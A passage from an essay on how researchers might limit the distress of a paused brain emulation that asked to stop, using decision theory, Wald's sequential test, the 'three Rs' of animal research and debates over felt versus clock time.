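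Outsiders would first have to know that the copies had existed. Chomanski thinks emulations would be difficult to create in secret because the work takes so many people and resources, and he suggests that agencies might detect hidden laboratories by their energy use. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, 80 copies running for five minutes each would occupy the whole supercomputer for 33 days, which would be hard to hide. But on faster hardware, one operator with a snapshot could run the same test overnight.

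## How few reruns would be enough, and what could replace them?

Each rerun may add distress, so the researchers should make as few as they can. How many they need depends on what they would do with the results, and for some decisions they need none.

### When no result would change the decision

A test can improve a decision only if at least one possible result would lead to a different choice. Decision theorists call the average improvement the value of information, and it can be zero even for a very accurate test.

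In the invented case, the researchers have paused the run and must decide whether to end it permanently. They start from the probabilities used earlier: 30 per cent for a passing fluctuation, 30 per cent for a shared fault and 40 per cent for a settled wish. They have agreed to end the run only if the probability of a settled wish reaches 75 per cent. Every rerun inherits any shared fault, so repeated requests can't raise that probability above 57 per cent, and reruns without a request lower it. No number of reruns could lead them to end the run, so for this decision reruns have drawbacks and no benefit.

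They also have to decide whether to investigate the request or simply resume the run. Suppose investigating causes 30 minutes of distress, because they have to wake the paused instance and question it. Resuming adds no distress if the request was a fluctuation, but if it came from a fault or a settled wish, the emulation spends 600 minutes in distress before anyone responds. Without reruns, resuming causes an average of 0.7 × 600 = 420 minutes of distress, so they should investigate.

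A single rerun can't justify resuming. If it ends in a request, the case for investigating gets stronger. If it doesn't, the probability of a fault or a settled wish falls to 13 per cent, but the average loss from resuming is still 76 minutes. A second rerun without a request lowers the probability to 0.9 per cent and the average loss to about 5 minutes, so the researchers should then resume. They should therefore plan two reruns and make the second only if the first ends without a request. If each rerun lasts a minute, the plan takes 1.3 minutes on average and saves 4.8.

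If investigating took only 3 minutes, no plan would be worthwhile. Even a perfect test would avoid the investigation only 30 per cent of the time, saving 0.9 minutes on average, and a single rerun takes a minute. The plan also fails if the emulation often keeps a settled wish to itself. If it expressed the wish in only half of its reruns, two silent reruns would still leave a 34 per cent probability of a fault or a settled wish.

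### What ten requests in ten can establish

Suppose that the researchers make ten reruns from minute 40 and all ten end in a request. If q is the chance that a rerun ends without one, the probability of this result is (1 − q)¹⁰. When q is 10 per cent, that probability is 35 per cent, so an emulation that sometimes doesn't ask could easily produce ten requests in a row. When q is 40 per cent, it is only 0.6 per cent. Statisticians usually rule out values of q that give the result a probability below 5 per cent. Solving (1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on q, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent.

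For n reruns, the bound q is roughly 3/n, an estimate known as the rule of three. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small. For ten reruns the rule gives 30 per cent, which is a little too high, but the estimate improves as n grows.

| Reruns, all ending in a request | Upper bound on q | Rule of three |
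|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |

The first ten reruns lower the bound from 100 to 26 per cent, and the next twenty lower it only from 26 to 9.5 per cent. Few decisions would depend on whether the emulation asks to stop in 90 or 95 per cent of reruns, so the later reruns are unlikely to be worth making.

Three recurrences leave a bound of 63 per cent, although they nearly ruled out a fluctuation in the earlier calculation. That calculation compared only two recurrence rates, 20 and 95 per cent, which are easy to tell apart, while the bound allows for any rate.

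### Stopping when the answer is clear

Researchers who always make ten reruns will often make more than they need. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that lets factory inspectors decide after each item whether to stop or continue inspecting. Researchers could use it after each rerun to distinguish a steady request, which recurs in 90 per cent of reruns, from a wavering one, which recurs in 50 per cent.

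They keep a score that starts at 1. A rerun that ends in a request has a probability of 0.9 under the higher rate and 0.5 under the lower, so they multiply the score by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A rerun without a request has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, so they multiply it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The score is therefore the probability of all the results so far under the higher rate divided by their probability under the lower.

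The researchers want at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong in either direction. Wald's rule is to accept the higher rate when the score reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the lower rate when it falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. Any series of results that brings the score to 19 is at least 19 times as likely under the higher rate, so if a steady emulation reaches 19 about 95 per cent of the time, a wavering one can reach it only about 5 per cent of the time.

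Five requests in a row bring the score to 18.9, just short of the limit of 19, and a sixth brings it to 34. Two silent reruns at the start bring it down to 0.04, which is below 1/19, so the test ends. If only the first rerun is silent, the emulation has to ask in all of the next eight before the researchers can accept the higher rate. On average, the test takes between eight and nine reruns if the true rate is 90 per cent and between six and seven if it is 50 per cent. A plan with a fixed number of reruns would need 13 to keep both errors below 5 per cent.

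The saving is lost if the researchers start all the reruns at once, as they may be tempted to do when they have a large computer. They also need to set a maximum number of reruns in advance, because the test tends to run longest when the true rate is about 70 per cent. That rate lies between the two candidates, so the score drifts up and down and the test could end with either answer. In that case, the researchers could stop at 13 reruns and report that the request was neither steady nor evenly balanced.

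### Counting minutes

Russell and Burch (1959) founded the modern study of how to reduce distress in laboratory animals with *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*. Tannenbaum and Bennett (2015), in *Russell and Burch's 3Rs Then and Now*, explain that Russell and Burch thought of total distress as a sum of products, each an amount of pain or fear multiplied by the number of animals that experience it. For an emulation, researchers can multiply the number of instances by the minutes each one runs. Six reruns from minute 40 to minute 41 add six minutes of possible distress, while six from minute 0 add up to 246.

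The second figure is a maximum, because the emulation may be comfortable for most of the 41 minutes. A procedure may distress only some of the animals, often unpredictably, and Russell and Burch call this aspect its incidence. In the earlier example, in one out of five runs from minute 0, the emulation came to believe that its friends had abandoned it. If this usually happened at about minute 20 and made the remaining 21 minutes miserable, six reruns would contain an average of about 25 minutes of distress. That is still about four times the distress of six reruns from minute 40, so to justify using the earlier snapshot, the researchers would need a question that only it could answer.

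Multiplying can also hide a choice. Tannenbaum and Bennett point out that an experimenter can sometimes choose between making a few animals suffer badly and making many suffer less, with the same total distress. They find no answer in Russell and Burch about which to prefer, and they regard the choice as ethical rather than scientific. Researchers could likewise question one instance for six minutes or six instances for one minute each. The single instance would remember the earlier minutes and might become desperate. The other option would create six new instances, each of which would have a bad minute.

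### Fast runs and slow runs

One minute of emulated brain activity can take different amounts of real time to run. The Fudan simulation ran 120 times slower than a living brain, but future hardware might run an emulation a thousand times faster than a living brain.

| Way of counting | Six reruns from minute 40 | Six reruns from minute 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation's own time | 6 minutes | 246 minutes |
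| Clock time at the Fudan speed | 12 hours | 20.5 days |
| Clock time at 1,000 times brain speed | 0.36 seconds | 14.8 seconds |

Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues against counting the emulation's own time, though doing so seems natural because we usually judge how well a life goes from the point of view of the person living it. He asks whether a pain is worse because time feels slower while it lasts. This is different from how long people believe the pain lasted, since someone who has been in pain for six minutes is no better off for thinking it was five.

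Mogensen considers two accounts of felt time. On the first, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to the events around us, as some people report after car crashes. He finds it implausible that a pain of the same intensity gets worse just because thoughts move faster alongside it. On the second, experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and more frames mean more felt time. He asks why the number of frames should matter, since a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and its pain would surely be worse the longer it lasted, even though it would have no frames to count.

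More frames would make a pain worse if there were gaps of unconsciousness between them, but only because they would fill more clock time with pain. If each frame lasted x milliseconds and each gap y, filling the gaps could make the pain at most 1 + y/x times as bad. With frames and gaps of equal length, it could be at most twice as bad, however fast the mind runs.

Cases like Simone's still draw many people to felt time. Tiny probes record all her neural activity from birth to death, and after she dies people simulate her whole life several times, with some runs taking under an hour and others taking decades. If the simulations are conscious, every copy seems to have the same experiences, and no copy could tell how fast she was running. It is hard to believe that the slow copies suffer far more pain than the fast ones.

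Mogensen replies that we can call the copies' experiences indistinguishable only after deciding which moments to compare. If we compare them by the clock, Simone is a baby when a fast copy is already old. If we compare them by felt time, we have assumed what we wanted to prove. If we allow any matching that works, he argues, we get an absurd result. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a steady pain for either one second or two. Every moment of the longer pain matches some moment of the shorter one, so the two would count as indistinguishable, but the longer pain is surely worse.

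Mogensen doesn't claim to have shown that clock time is the right measure, and he gives some credence to the idea that neither measure matters in itself. Clock time is also a questionable measure for emulations, because pausing one overnight presumably doesn't prolong its headache, and a slow run may be little more than a run with many short pauses. At the Fudan speed, simulating 0.1 milliseconds takes 12 milliseconds, and the processors may spend much of that time waiting for data.

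The researchers can choose a speed without settling whether felt time or clock time matters, because running faster reduces the harm if clock time matters and makes no difference if felt time does. But at 1,000 times brain speed, a minute of the emulation's time lasts 0.06 seconds by the clock, so nobody could talk to the emulation or notice that something was wrong. Software would have to ask the question and apply the stopping rule. That may be acceptable for one minute with recorded speech, but not for 41 minutes of conversation. The researchers also shouldn't make a thousand reruns just because they take only a minute by the clock, since they could add up to nearly 17 hours of distress in the emulation's own time.

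### Replacing a rerun

Every project that experiments on living vertebrates in the United Kingdom needs a licence, and applicants must weigh harms against benefits. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, mentions this and suggests that something like Russell and Burch's "three Rs" of animal research might also guide work on some digital creatures. Replacement means using insentient material instead of conscious animals. Reduction means using fewer animals to get the same amount and precision of information. Refinement means making distress rarer or milder for the animals researchers still use.

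Wald's test is one form of reduction. Another is to remove unwanted variation, which Russell and Burch note gives greater precision and so requires fewer animals. The researchers could play a recording of the question, so that a researcher's tired tone didn't add to the variation between reruns. They should still let the random numbers vary, because they are measuring the effect of chance.

The three Rs take the purpose of an experiment as given. Tannenbaum and Bennett stress that Russell and Burch didn't want minimising distress to compromise sound science. Researchers could therefore follow all three and still measure a recurrence rate that nobody needs. They should first ask whether any result would change their decision, and then how to get it with less distress.

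Activity saved during the first run can be read without running the emulation again. The record might show a burst of abnormal firing just before the word "stop". But it can't show what would have happened with different random numbers, so it can't give a recurrence rate. It also covers only what somebody chose to save.

The researchers could also check the wiring in the snapshot against the images from the original scan. This helps show whether a shared fault produced the request, which reruns can't do. Suppose the check has the same invented pass rates as the fidelity tests, 90 per cent for a sound emulation and 30 per cent for a faulty one. Before any reruns, a pass would change the probabilities to 37.5 per cent for a fluctuation, 12.5 for a fault and 50 for a settled wish. Two recurrences would then raise the probability of a settled wish to 78 per cent, above the 75 the researchers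 had required. The check hurts nobody, and passing it would make reruns useful for the decision to end the run, which they weren't before. If the emulation failed the check, the probability of a fault would be 75 per cent, and no number of recurrences could raise the probability of a settled wish above 16 per cent. The researchers should then look for a repair instead of making reruns.

The comparison needs the original images and can't detect errors in the scan. A human reconstruction will probably contain many small errors, and the researchers would have to judge which could affect the emulation's mood or reasoning. Many mismatches in the visual cortex, for example, might have nothing to do with the request to stop.

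### Running part of the model

Researchers could also recompute only the speech circuits from recorded signals, which could reveal whether a fault there had garbled the request. If the circuits worked properly, they would still not know whether the rest of the brain would send the same signals again.

Balls, in *Bill Russell, Rex Burch and the Three Rs*, recalls Russell and Burch's warning about the "high-fidelity fallacy", the assumption that the best models for humans are always the animals most like us. A few circuits may answer a question about speech better than a whole emulation, because less else is going on in them. But a settled wish to stop depends on memory, mood and reasoning together, so any part large enough to reveal that wish would contain most of what might make the emulation able to suffer.

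Sandberg told Live Science that researchers might leave the pain systems out of animal emulations to avoid cruelty. This would be a poor way to test a request to stop that might come from pain, because it would remove the cause of the request along with the suffering. It also would not prevent grief or fear. Leaving out memory might not help either. The mind Mogensen describes has almost no memory but can still be in pain, and two seconds of its pain are worse than one.

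A partial model could be worse off than a whole one. If it included the circuits for pain and mood but not speech, it might suffer without being able to ask anyone to stop. Nobody knows how much of a brain is enough for suffering. Bostrom imagines two pest exterminators about to gas a sealed building when one of them hears what might be knocking. The other argues that they should go ahead because they can't be certain anyone is inside. That would be reckless, and so would calling a partial model insentient because nobody has proved otherwise. A model of the speech circuits alone is a reasonable candidate to replace reruns. A model that includes the pain or mood circuits should count as an instance, and the researchers should add its minutes to the total.

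### Relieving distress before a rerun

Russell and Burch distinguished distress that a procedure unavoidably causes, even when experimenters carry it out perfectly, from distress that is an accidental by-product. Tannenbaum and Bennett give the example of a painkiller experiment, in which some animals may have to be in pain. If the emulation has a headache at minute 40, the headache is necessary only for a test of its effect on the request. In any other test it is a by-product, and the researchers should give the simulated painkiller before the instance starts to run.

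A rerun with relief shows whether the emulation wants to stop when it is comfortable, which is closer to what the researchers have to decide than how often the original state leads to a request. But it can't show that frequency, so they can't add its result to the score in Wald's test.

They should relieve only the headache, because a drug that numbed the emulation's grief might change what it wanted before anyone asked.

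The researchers can make the remaining reruns gentler by pausing each one as soon as the emulation asks to stop. This shortens reruns that start from minute 40 by only seconds. It could shorten those that start from minute 0 far more, because an instance that asks at minute 15 has already given its answer, and running it for the other 26 minutes would only add to its distress.
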